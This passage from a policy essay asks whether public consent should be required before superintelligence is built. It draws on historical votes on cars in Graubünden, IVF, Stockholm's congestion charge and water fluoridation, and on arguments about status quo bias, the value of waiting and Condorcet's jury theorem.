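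Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each person will cooperate only if confident that the others will. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each company, racing ahead is worth 1 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0. A company should then slow down if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above one third. If it has five rivals and each independently slows down with probability 0.8, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, just below one third. At 0.85 each, it rises to 0.44, and slowing down becomes the better choice. A modest gain in trust could therefore be enough, and they think it requires outside verification and a witness whom every side believes, a role the assembly is meant to fill.

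This depends on the payoffs. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world may prefer racing even when it is sure that its rivals would stop, and no witness can change that preference. The assembly would also have no power of its own to stop anyone, so governments or companies would have to agree in advance to obey it. Without that agreement, they could build superintelligence even if the assembly told them that the public did not consent.

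## Technologies the public first rejected and later accepted

On 16 November 2025, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast Anderson Cooper's interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Cooper remarked that nobody had voted on the upheaval AI might bring. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports Amodei's view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

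Amodei proposed regulation rather than a vote. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) questioned his motives, suggesting that he favoured the kind of rules Anthropic could afford. Bolt (2026) wrote about the exchange in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* for the conservative website Townhall.

A familiar answer to Cooper is that if people had to vote on every advance, they would still be living in mud huts. This combines a prediction that voters would always refuse with a judgement that refusing would be a mistake. The prediction is easier to check, because some voters have been able to vote on advances.

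### Ten votes on cars in Graubünden

On 17 August 1900 the government of Graubünden, a canton in eastern Switzerland, banned cars from all its roads after they had endangered mail coaches and other traffic several times. The cantonal parliament tried to open some roads in 1906, for a fee of 50 francs, but opponents forced a referendum and won it. In 1910 parliament opened a single stretch, from the border to the capital, Chur. Voters responded by passing a citizens' initiative that wrote the total ban into law and removed the government's power to grant exceptions. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court recounts this history in *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920*, its judgment on a challenge to the ban.

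In *Die Strassengeschichte des Kantons Graubünden vom 19. Jahrhundert bis in die Gegenwart*, Schiedt and Stirnimann (2015) count ten votes between 1907 and 1925. Seven of them show how opinion changed.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1907 | Open some roads for a fee | Rejected |
| March 1911 | Write a total ban into law | Approved |
| March 1920 | Allow limited use under strict conditions | Rejected, 14,644 to 6,754 |
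| March 1921 | Allow cars for medical purposes, fire brigades and some professions | Approved |
| June 1923 | Open some roads on trial | Approved |
| January 1925 | Let cars stay after the trial | Rejected, so the total ban returned |
| June 1925 | Lift the ban | Approved with 52% |

Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* describes nine refusals to allow cars followed by one acceptance, but leaves out two partial openings. Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925* records the vote of 1921, and old press reports in the archive of Zwischengas, a classic-car magazine, describe the trial that voters approved in 1923.

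The opponents had practical reasons. Schiedt and Stirnimann mention the danger to other road users, the threat to farmers and hauliers who earned money from horse-drawn traffic, and the risk that cars would put the Rhaetian Railway out of business soon after the canton had bought a majority stake in it. In *Graubünden’s hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025), the historian Simon Bundi says people also doubted whether so few taxpayers could maintain so many roads for cars. Most early motorists were rich visitors, while residents would have had to pay for the roads and breathe the dust.

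War and public transport strengthened the case for cars. Landwehr (2024) explains in *Graubünden* that horses became scarce in the First World War, and that in 1919 the first Post Bus route cut the journey from Reichenau to Flims by almost three hours. Even so, more than two thirds of voters rejected a limited opening to cars the following year. Schiedt and Stirnimann attribute the eventual acceptance of cars to two later developments. The federal government was threatening to lift the ban itself, and other cantons were raising useful sums from taxes on cars and petrol, which they could spend on their roads.

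Some people suspected that the authorities had chosen June for the vote because farmers who opposed cars would be in the mountain pastures with their cattle. At the 1920 turnout, a 52% result would be a lead of about 850 votes, so the absent farmers could have changed the outcome. Women could not vote on cantonal questions until 1972. The car ban would have survived if lifting it had required a two-thirds majority.

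Voters in Graubünden could refuse the car, and they eventually accepted it after 25 years. The delay did relatively little harm because engineers elsewhere kept improving the car and other cantons worked out how to tax and police it, so Graubünden could copy what worked. Under a global prohibition on superintelligence, there would be no other place to copy from.

Voters who refuse everything at first may accept a narrower proposal later. The canton still restricted cars after voters accepted them in June 1925. Steiner reports speed limits of 12 km/h in towns and villages and 40 km/h elsewhere, and the canton continued to ban vans and lorries from valleys that had a railway.

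### IVF and the Moon landing

People often say that the public first recoiled from "test-tube babies" and later accepted them. These babies are conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the uterus. The first, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, Kiefer recalls a good deal of controversy that year, on both ideological and health grounds.

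But most people were not against IVF. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* cites an American poll from August 1978 in which 60% favoured IVF and 53% said they would try it if they could not have a child. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that some people are rewriting the history, and that Louise Brown's birth was a source of wonder, and of hope to millions of infertile couples. IVF would probably have passed a national vote that August, but it would have failed if every organised group had needed to agree, because anti-abortion groups objected.

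The American poll was taken after a successful birth, so it cannot show what people would have said when nobody knew whether the procedure would work. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose moderately from an already high 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in May 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying the frozen embryos it creates, and 43% disagreed. Some Americans therefore approve of IVF but object to something its users routinely do.

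The Apollo programme is a better example of early opposition. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, most Americans told Gallup that they did not want to spend the estimated 40 billion dollars on it, and for much of the decade pollsters found little enthusiasm for the cost. Decades later, large majorities said it had been worth the money. But these later respondents did not have to weigh the programme against schools or tax cuts, as those in 1961 did, because the money had already been spent and the astronauts were home.

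The Apollo program never faced a referendum. Congress funded it year after year, although many constituents thought it cost too much. Congress then cut the budget before the first landing. A rule that accepts the consent of elected representatives can therefore allow projects that would fail a direct vote.

### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm let people try a charge for driving into the city centre before they voted on it. Most residents opposed the charge, and the city's leading Social Democrats had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one. After a deal with the Greens, they introduced it anyway, as a trial from January to July 2006. Traffic into and out of the zone fell by about a fifth.

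The city held its referendum that September, several weeks after the charge had stopped. About 53% of those who voted yes or no wanted it back. The national government made it permanent in August 2007, and in surveys a few years later roughly two thirds of residents supported it.

Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most rejected the charge. Their residents also had to pay it if they drove into the city. The usual account that Stockholm's public changed its mind therefore depends on counting only the people who lived inside the city limits, who got most of the benefit.

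Graubünden also ran a trial before a vote, with a different result. Its partial opening lapsed automatically at the end of 1924, and according to a report from the following weeks, available from Zwischengas, the total ban was back in force after a vote on 18 January 1925. This suggests that familiarity with a technology does not guarantee consent to it. Voters accepted cars just five months later, which seems too soon for cars to have become noticeably safer or quieter.

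### Status quo bias works in both directions

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in their 1988 paper *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. In one experiment, people imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among four investments, such as government bonds or shares in a risky company. Some were told the inheritance was in cash, and others that most of it was already in one of the four investments. People tended to choose an investment more often when they already held it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw a similar pattern among Harvard employees, where long-serving staff were less likely than new staff to choose recently introduced health plans.

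The comparison with a neutral version makes this evidence of bias. If 30% of people choose an option when it is one of several and 45% choose it when it is labeled as their current one, the label accounts for 15 percentage points. A referendum has no neutral version, so when voters keep a ban, the result alone doesn't show how many of them would have chosen it if it weren't already in place.

In 1920, seven people, later joined by a few more, asked Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court to strike down Graubünden's ban on cars. They pointed out that no other canton still banned cars completely. The judges considered whether the ban rested on serious public interests or only on whim and dislike of novelty. They found that dust, fumes and danger to pedestrians were serious concerns, especially in the mountains, and left it to the canton to weigh these against the benefits. The judgment shows that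 people can resist a new technology for reasons that would still apply if the technology were old, though it doesn't show that the ban was wise.

People who use status quo bias to dismiss early opposition also have to apply it to later approval. Once Stockholm's charge became permanent, it was the status quo, so the same bias would have raised support for it. The September 2006 vote is better evidence, because the charge was not in effect and voters had to choose to bring it back. Likewise, few people in Graubünden would vote to ban cars today, but they live among roads, jobs and holiday resorts that developed around the car, so their preference is little evidence of what the voters of 1907 should have chosen.

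### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status quo bias and applies it to the enhancement of human intelligence. Someone who thinks that making people cleverer would do more harm than good is asked whether making people *less* clever would be an improvement. If they say no to that too, they must believe that intelligence is already at or near its best level, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present level because it is the present level.

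Applied to a ban on superintelligence, the test goes like this:

1. Choose something that can go up or down. The natural choice is the ability of the most powerful AI system that the law lets anyone build.
2. Ask whether raising it to superintelligence would be bad. Supporters of the ban say yes, at least under present conditions.
3. Ask whether lowering it would be good, for example by withdrawing today's systems and returning to those of 2022.
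4. If lowering it would also be bad, ask why the best level should lie between the two, and what reason there is for drawing the line at one point in particular.

A person who says yes at the third step passes the test, because they think AI has already gone too far, which may be wrong but isn't status quo bias. People who want to freeze AI at exactly today's level have the hardest time passing. If they would have frozen it at the 2024 level in 2024 and now prefer the 2026 level, they seem to prefer whatever level is current.

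The Statement doesn't ask for that freeze, so its supporters can argue that ability is useful up to a point and then becomes dangerous, just as someone can want more water in a reservoir but object to filling it above the top of the dam. They do need evidence of where the danger begins, other than the fact that nobody has reached that point yet.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are, including the disruption of changing them. Switching the side of the road a country drives on may not be worth the trouble, even if the other side would have been slightly better to begin with. But a transition happens once, and its benefits can last indefinitely. Amodei's forecast of lost jobs implies a very large disruption, but CBS News also reports his hope that AI could fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years. If both are right, the disruption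 is a reason for a slower transition with help for people who lose their work, but refusing permanently would need a much stronger justification.

Risk is a stronger reason to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change may also turn out better than expected, so uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the status quo. Their reply is fair when the possible harm is about as large as the possible benefit and people can recover from it, but much less persuasive when the harm is human extinction, because no later success could make up for that.

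Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a treatment that keeps it where it was. Years later the poison disappears, and the treatment will now make people more intelligent than they were before the poison. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people wouldn't reverse the treatment at that point, it probably would have been good to take it even without the poison.

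A similar thought experiment separates two objections to superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence has run safely for twenty years and a fault is about to destroy it permanently. Opponents who would repair it object only to the risk of creating it, while those who would let it go object to living with superintelligence at all, perhaps because it leaves people without work or dignity. Proof of safety could persuade the first group but not the second. The 30% of Americans in the 2025 poll who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI probably include both groups.

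### What a list of successes leaves out

People who make the mud-huts argument take their examples from technologies they now use, so they overlook those the public never accepted. This would be a problem even if every refusal in Graubünden had been pure prejudice. Suppose that majorities opposed 100 technologies, that the public later welcomed 30 of them, and that the other 70 disappeared or stayed unpopular. A list drawn from everyday life would contain only the 30, and a reader could conclude that the public always comes to accept what it first opposed, when it did so in only 30% of cases.

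| | Later welcomed | Later regretted, or still opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed at first | Cars in Graubünden, Stockholm's charge | Nuclear power in Austria, genetically modified crops in Switzerland |
| Accepted at first | IVF | Leaded petrol, asbestos |

In November 1978, just over half of Austrian voters rejected switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The plant never opened, and Austria still has no nuclear power. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it repeatedly. Many American towns have kept voting against adding fluoride to their water. Lasting opposition doesn't prove that the opponents are right, but it does mean that nobody can assume a rejected technology will be popular in twenty years.

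Experts approved leaded petrol, which later proved harmful. In 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the lead additive, which stopped engines from knocking. The Surgeon General called a conference the next year, sales paused, and a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban. Motorists around the world burned the fuel for decades, until Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A public vote might also have allowed leaded petrol, but the episode counts against the view that expert approval is enough.

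Asbestos was cheap, strong and fireproof, and builders used it for most of the twentieth century. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so a seven-month trial like Stockholm's would have shown the benefits but not the cancers.

Some technologies that were later accepted still caused the harms their opponents predicted. People complained about the noise and danger of cars in Graubünden in 1907. Steiner notes that traffic in the canton's towns and villages did bring noise, air pollution and accidents, and that the canton has spent heavily on bypasses. Its residents may well think the benefits outweigh these harms.

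### Whether buying a product counts as consent

A critic could say that a formal vote is unnecessary because people already show what they accept by what they buy. Nobody held a referendum on IVF, and Kiefer reports more than a million births from it in its first 25 years. A purchase is also better evidence of acceptance than an answer to a pollster, since the buyer gives something up. And one couple can use IVF while their neighbours refuse it, whereas a referendum applies the same decision to both households.

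Treating purchases as votes works best when buyers bear most of the consequences, so it works badly for cars. According to Schiedt and Stirnimann, only one person in sixty in Graubünden had a motor vehicle at the end of the 1930s. Everyone else shared the road with those vehicles, and purchases don't measure whether they agreed to the side effects. Purchases also understate support for cars, because some people wanted one but couldn't afford it, and others benefited from the Post Bus without buying a vehicle.

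The gap between the people who chose a technology and the people it affected was even wider with leaded petrol. Drivers could at least have bought something else, but children who lived beside the road had no choice. Even IVF is disputed in this way, because people who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person think IVF involves someone besides the couple and the clinic.

Later purchases can also be less voluntary than earlier ones. Swissinfo calls the car indispensable for many people in remote parts of Graubünden. That is partly because the canton spent a century building roads, and because jobs and shops moved to places people could drive to. People who buy a car because they can't get to work without one have accepted this situation without necessarily choosing it.

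Superintelligence would be an extreme case because, if it escaped control, it would harm people who had never used AI. Paying for a chatbot also doesn't mean agreeing to whatever its developer builds next. Some developers seem to have understood that they might need wider approval. thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company had to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or angry people would not let it build the technology. Selling an idea to the public can be part of obtaining consent if the public can still say no.

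### When it pays to wait

Stockholm tried its congestion charge for seven months before voting on it. Trying superintelligence before a vote would likewise let people judge it from experience instead of guesswork, but their consent would be useful only if they could still refuse at the end of the trial. Stockholm's voters could refuse because the city could switch the charge off. When the trial ended, the streets went back to normal, and drivers who had paid the charge were only slightly poorer.

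In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of a natural area to explain why it matters whether a decision can be reversed. Somebody who leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, after learning more about its value, but damming it now removes that choice. The lost option should therefore be counted as an additional cost of development, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

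For example, suppose a technology that nobody can undo has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of 200.

- Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.
- Waiting is better if it reveals which case is true. Suppose the delay reduces the gain to 90. Society then builds only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.
- A reversible trial is better still. If people can stop it after losing only 5, trying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 5 = 89.5.

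In this example, building now seems worthwhile, but waiting is better. When a technology is reversible, the same reasoning favours an early trial. Opponents of Stockholm's congestion charge who wanted a vote before the trial were asking residents to decide with less information than they could easily have had.

Waiting has this value only if people learn something from it, which Dean Ball doubts they could do under a ban. If society waits, learns nothing and builds anyway, the expected value is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61, which is worse than building at once. With these numbers, delay is better only if it has more than a 45% chance of settling the question. Supporters of a ban therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research and allow experiments on weaker systems.

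The size of the risk matters just as much. On Ball's estimate of a 0.01% chance of disaster, a delay that forfeits a tenth of the gain is worthwhile only if the disaster would be about a thousand times as large as the gain. Someone who counts all future generations might say that extinction is easily that bad, but someone who counts mainly the people now alive might disagree, particularly if superintelligence could have saved many of them. Delay is also irreversible for patients who die before a cure arrives, and its harms include those deaths.

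A trial of superintelligence would be reversible only if its operators could shut the system down and undo what it had done. That ability is much of what scientists would have to establish before the trial. Developers can run reversible trials of weaker systems, and Graubünden introduced motor vehicles in roughly this way. It had 22 licensed vehicles after the wartime authorisation of 1918, then allowed fire engines and doctors' cars, then opened a few roads until a fixed date. But each step used the same kind of machine that voters would later be asked to accept everywhere. A safe trial of today's AI is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could outthink the people running the test.

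## Votes on water fluoridation

Fluoridation means adding fluoride to public drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Distillations' *Pipe Dreams* (2011) dates the practice to 25 January 1945, when workers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding powdered sodium fluoride to the water supply. Most American dental and medical associations have supported it since the 1950s, but many towns that voted on it rejected it. Critics who expect uninformed majorities to overrule experts can point to this long record. The case also resembles a situation in which most of the relevant scientists are satisfied, as the Statement's first condition requires, but the public has yet to agree, as its second requires.

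### Why the early referendums failed

Conservative groups in Wisconsin protested almost immediately. According to Mazur (2001), they argued that fluoride was a rat poison in higher doses and that medicating everyone through the tap was a step towards socialism. The movement spread across the country, and fluoridation usually lost when communities voted on it. Martin (1989) likewise reports in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* that voters rejected it in most referendums over several decades.

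Polls taken before a campaign often showed large majorities in favour, which suggests that support fell during the campaign. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the journal Science in 1968 that disagreement between apparent experts confused voters. Most voters, he thought, could not tell how much more authority the American Dental Association had than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition, so they concluded that the science was in doubt and voted against fluoridation because that looked safer. Sapolsky thought this made direct votes a bad way to settle such questions. Newspapers may have added to the confusion by giving both sides similar space. *Fluoridation advocacy in referenda where media coverage is balanced yet biased* (2018) examined 234 articles on 11 referendums in three American cities between 1956 and 2013, and described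 the coverage as balanced yet biased.

Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal looked instead at city government, in a 1969 study of more than 700 cities that Martin summarises. Officials tended to adopt fluoridation in cities where political parties were in charge and residents had little say. In cities where non-partisan government made it easier for residents to take part, fluoridation was more likely to go to a public vote, and voters usually rejected it.

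The share of fluoridation referendums that fail is a poor measure of public opposition. Suppose that out of 100 towns, 70 adopt fluoridation without a referendum, 30 hold one, and 20 of those 30 reject it. Two thirds of the referendums have failed, but only a fifth of the towns have rejected fluoridation. The 70 councils that didn't hold one may have had their residents' support, or may just have avoided asking.

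Crain and his colleagues also found that the most educated communities had the most trouble with fluoridation, which weakens the claim that ignorance was to blame. But in Portland and Wichita, precincts with more college graduates gave fluoridation more support, so the finding doesn't show that educated individuals opposed it. Educated towns may have had more trouble because more of their residents knew how to force a referendum.

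### Portland, Calgary and other later votes

In September 2012 the city council of Portland, Oregon, voted 5–0 to fluoridate the water, as High Country News' *Don't drink the water* recounts. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in May 2013 about 60% of voters rejected fluoridation. *Why Portland Is Wrong About Water Fluoridation*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, says Portland has got the science wrong four times since 1956. Portland's water system also supplied more than a dozen other cities, according to the piece, and their residents had no vote.

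Elsewhere fluoridation has done better.

| Vote | Fluoride in the water beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wichita, Kansas, 2012 | No | Voters refused to add it |
| Portland, Oregon, 2013 | No | About 60% refused to add it |
| Salina, Kansas, 2014 | Yes | Kept, 6,392 to 3,091 |
| Healdsburg, California, 2016 | Yes | Kept, 59% to 41% |
| Calgary, Alberta, 2021 | No, removed in 2011 | 62% voted to restore it |
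| Brigham City, Utah, 2023 | Yes | Kept by a large majority |
| Rutland, Vermont, 2024 | Yes | Kept, 2,031 to 1,334 |

Every place in the table except Calgary voted for what it already had. Wichita had also rejected fluoridation in 1964 and 1978, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country*. The table isn't a random sample, since dental groups publicise their victories, but votes held on a single day in November 2014 followed the same pattern. Aegis Dental Network's *Fluoridation Wins At the Polls in 7 US Cities* (2014) lists six cities that kept fluoride and one that restarted it.

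The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) says that American fluoridation votes now succeed more often than they fail. It attributes the failures to low turnout, confusing ballots, scare tactics and doctors' lack of campaign skills. Fluoridation does better than it did in the 1950s probably in part because many recent votes are on whether to *remove* fluoride that people have been drinking for decades. Voters' caution about change, which used to count against fluoridation, favors it in these votes.

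Healdsburg is especially relevant to superintelligence because its voters rejected a measure that would have imposed a moratorium on fluoride until its manufacturer could prove it "safe and effective". The Statement would similarly prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Press Democrat reported that the city had been fluoridating for more than 60 years. The vote suggests that people don't automatically require proof of safety first, at least for something they are used to, but nobody is used to superintelligence.

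Organised experts can also win these campaigns, though professional support doesn't guarantee success. Marso (2014), in *Voters in Salina, Kansas vote to keep fluoride in water*, reports that dentists and doctors led the effort to keep fluoride there. ADA News' *ADA program helps voters reject anti-fluoridation measure* describes how the state dental society used money from the national association to mail postcards to homes in Rutland. But the Oregon Dental Association's *Fluoride Measures Fail in Oregon* records defeats in Hillsboro and Lebanon.

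Calgary is the best case for seeing the harm from refusing fluoridation. Its voters rejected fluoridation several times before approving it in 1989, and in 2011 the city council stopped it without another public vote. Edmonton, the other large city in Alberta, kept fluoridating its water. In the 2018–19 school year, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues had the teeth of about 2,600 second-graders examined in each city. The children were about seven, so those who had always lived in Calgary had drunk little or no fluoridated water. About 65% of the Calgary children had decay or fillings in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton.

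Comparing two cities can mislead if they differ in other ways, such as income or diet. McLaren and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, and the gap remained. Their earlier research had found decay rising in both cities but more clearly in Calgary, which also suggests that ending fluoridation was part of the reason. Calgary's elected council had overridden the experts, but in October 2021 the city's voters sided with the experts and chose to bring fluoridation back. The city resumed it in June 2025 after upgrading its equipment.

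Something similar happened in Pinellas County, Florida, where commissioners voted to stop fluoridation in 2011. Two of the commissioners who had voted to stop it lost their seats the next year, and the new commission restored it.

### The bans that nobody voted on

Utah became the first American state to ban fluoridation in March 2025. Until then, a locality needed a majority vote to start or stop fluoridating its water, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation* (2025). The state legislature replaced that rule with a law, quoted in ADA News' *Utah becomes first state to ban community water fluoridation*, that forbids anyone to add fluoride to a public system and forbids local governments to require or permit it. State officials told WUSF (2025), a public radio station, that about 1.6 million people were losing fluoridated water. They included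 the residents of Brigham City, who had voted to keep it 16 months earlier in a vote that TDA's *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water* (2023) reported "wasn't even close."

Florida followed in May. Its governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication", according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs measure banning fluoridation in Florida's public water systems* (2025). The ban was part of a farm bill that never mentions fluoride. FOX 13's *Florida joins Utah in banning fluoride from public water systems* explains that the bill instead restricts the additives that water systems may use. A voter could easily have read the bill without realizing that it banned fluoridation.

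Legislatures in other states have voted both for and against fluoridation. ADA News' *Connecticut bill defends community water fluoridation* reports that Connecticut wrote a level of 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L) into its own law, so that a change in federal advice would not alter it. Pluribus News counted fourteen states with some form of mandate in May 2025. In Tennessee, where about six million people drink fluoridated water, a proposed ban failed in committee by five votes to four. A similar bill had failed 6–3 the year before, according to the dental hygienist Azimipour. Bill Sponsor's *Kentucky House Bill 103* (2026) records that Kentucky's House passed a bill on fluoridation programmes in February 2026. In August, CareQuest Institute's *2026 community water fluoridation policy state legislative activity* (2026) still listed only Utah and Florida as states with bans.

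Local officials have also stopped fluoridation themselves. The Fluoride Action Network, which campaigns against fluoridation, counted 62 communities that ended, suspended or prevented it between September 2024 and April 2025, according to MultiState. Davie County, North Carolina, stopped in 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies, though officials also argued for individual choice (Blythe, 2026, in *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). A water district in High Ridge, Missouri, gave notice that it would stop in January 2027 (Stetina, in *High Ridge water district to cease fluoridation*).

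European countries didn't need referendums to reject fluoridation either. According to Martin, governments and administrators there usually made the decision, often nationally and after hearing from experts on both sides, and most of the programmes they tried had ended by the 1980s. Denmark's environment minister thought that several questions about health and the environment could hardly be settled. Many Europeans got fluoride from toothpaste, tablets or salt instead. Sapolsky wanted legislatures and agencies to decide such matters, but these bodies rejected fluoridation in much of Europe and have now done so in Utah and Florida.

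### The expert position also moved

Early supporters commonly claimed that fluoridation cut children's tooth decay by half. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, now puts the reduction at about 25%. In October 2024 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, estimated from studies since 1975 that starting fluoridation gives children about 0.25 fewer decayed baby teeth on average, and that the real effect could be zero. Its previous review, which relied mostly on older studies, put the reduction at about 1.8 teeth. The most likely reason for the drop is fluoride toothpaste, which became common in the 1970s and gives most children some of the same protection.

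Cochrane's estimate is for places that start fluoridating, and stopping may have a different effect. In a 2025 simulation in JAMA Health Forum, Sung Eun Choi and Lisa Simon estimated that ending fluoridation across the United States would cause about 25 million more decayed teeth in five years and cost $9.8 billion. Both figures depend on how much protection the model assumes fluoridation gives. Evidence from Calgary suggests that stopping can do a lot of harm, though the harm could be much smaller if Cochrane's estimate also applies to stopping.

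The evidence on safety also became less reassuring. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body that assesses chemicals, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure equivalent to drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L is associated with lower IQ in children. American cities aim for 0.7 mg/L, and the program said it had too little evidence to judge that level. Most of the studies came from countries where the water naturally contains more fluoride.

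A month later a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled on a lawsuit by opponents of fluoridation. The plaintiffs only had to show that fluoride at 0.7 mg/L creates an unreasonable risk, not that it lowers IQ. Regulators normally want a wide margin between the dose people receive and the dose linked to harm, and 1.5 mg/L, the level linked to harm, is only about twice 0.7. Chen ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond, but Courthouse News quotes him stressing that he had not found "with certainty" that fluoridated water injures people. The American Dental Association and 12 other groups urged the agency to appeal, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride*.

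The EPA appealed and won in May 2026 on a point of procedure. In the Ninth Circuit's *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the appeal judges held that Chen had taken over the case by refusing to rule after the first trial and waiting for the toxicology review, although both sides had asked him to decide without it. He must now rule on the first trial's evidence alone. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether 0.7 mg/L is an unreasonable risk. In E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, the plaintiffs' lawyer said that the agency had not disputed Chen's factual findings. In the Supreme Court's *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan gave the plaintiffs until 18 October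 to seek a further appeal.

The newer evidence is mostly reassuring. A 2025 review in JAMA Pediatrics, by scientists from the toxicology programme, again linked fluoride to lower IQ but found no clear association at concentrations below 1.5 mg/L in water. In November 2025 John Robert Warren and colleagues published a study in Science Advances that followed Americans from high school to about the age of 60. Those who had grown up with recommended levels of fluoride did slightly better on school tests and no worse later in life. The researchers inferred exposure from where people had lived, so differences between towns could explain the small advantage, but the study would probably have detected a loss of several IQ points.

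The EPA is running its own review of fluoride. It announced the methods in August 2026 (EPA, *Fluoride in Drinking Water*), and the review will cover brain development and damage to tooth enamel (WaterWorld, *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act*). The legal maximum, set in 1986, is 4.0 mg/L, well over twice the level in the toxicology programme's warning. But states and localities decide whether to add fluoride at all (EPA 2026).

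### Were the voters wrong?

If the early opponents believed that the recommended dose would poison them, they were almost certainly wrong. They were probably also wrong to think that fluoride did nothing for teeth. In the 1950s, before fluoride toothpaste was common, rejecting fluoridation would have harmed children's teeth more than it does now. Later evidence that fluoride might lower IQ doesn't vindicate the early opponents, because they didn't have it and it mainly concerns higher doses.

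Researchers have sometimes made opponents look more ignorant than they were. In 1977, three researchers surveyed people who had signed a petition against fluoridation in Massachusetts, and found that the signers who really opposed it scored worse on a list of 12 statements. To get full marks, respondents had to *disagree* that the long-term effects had not been thoroughly tested, and agree that fluoridation could cut cavities by 50–60%. Martin objected in 1989 that some reputable scientists would have failed both items. Government toxicologists have since asked for more evidence on long-term effects, and current estimates of the reduction in cavities are far below 50–60%.

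Martin sometimes gives the dissenting scientists more credit than the balance of evidence supports, though he concedes that the major medical authorities all disagreed with them. His better point is that a vote on fluoridation is also a vote on values. Two people can accept the same studies and still disagree on whether a town should put something in everybody's water when those who want it could take a tablet. Supporters can answer that poor families are the least likely to buy tablets and that young children don't choose their own dental care.

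The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who favoured fluoridation, similarly thought that many voters knew the limits of their technical knowledge and were voting on whether to force something on a neighbour who objected (*Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote*, The Washington Post, 1969). He suggested fluoridating the water only in alternate weeks, so that objectors could store water from the other weeks, though he expected very few to bother.

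The fluoridation votes are not enough to support the critics' case against requiring public consent. Some voters rejected fluoridation because they misjudged the danger. Others may have understood the danger but objected to having fluoridation imposed on them, and a yes-or-no vote does not distinguish the two groups.

### What the jury theorem predicts

Condorcet's theorem applies only to the factual part of a fluoridation vote. If 101 independent voters are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time, compared with 16% if the probability is 0.45. The majority's accuracy therefore seems to depend on whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

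In Salina, 67% of the 9,483 people who voted supported fluoride, compared with about 40% of a much larger electorate in Portland. Chance cannot explain a gap that size. If each Salina voter had the same independent probability of supporting fluoride, the share in favour would almost always land within about one percentage point of that probability. Voters in the two cities must have differed in what they had heard, what they valued or what they were used to.

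Shared sources of information make a large electorate much less reliable than its size suggests. If 1,005 voters judge independently and each is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If they instead form five equal groups, each copying a different newspaper or dentist that is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right only 59% of the time, because there are only five independent opinions. Copying also limits the damage when people tend to be wrong. With five sources at 0.45, the majority is still right 41% of the time, whereas a majority of 1,005 independent voters would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

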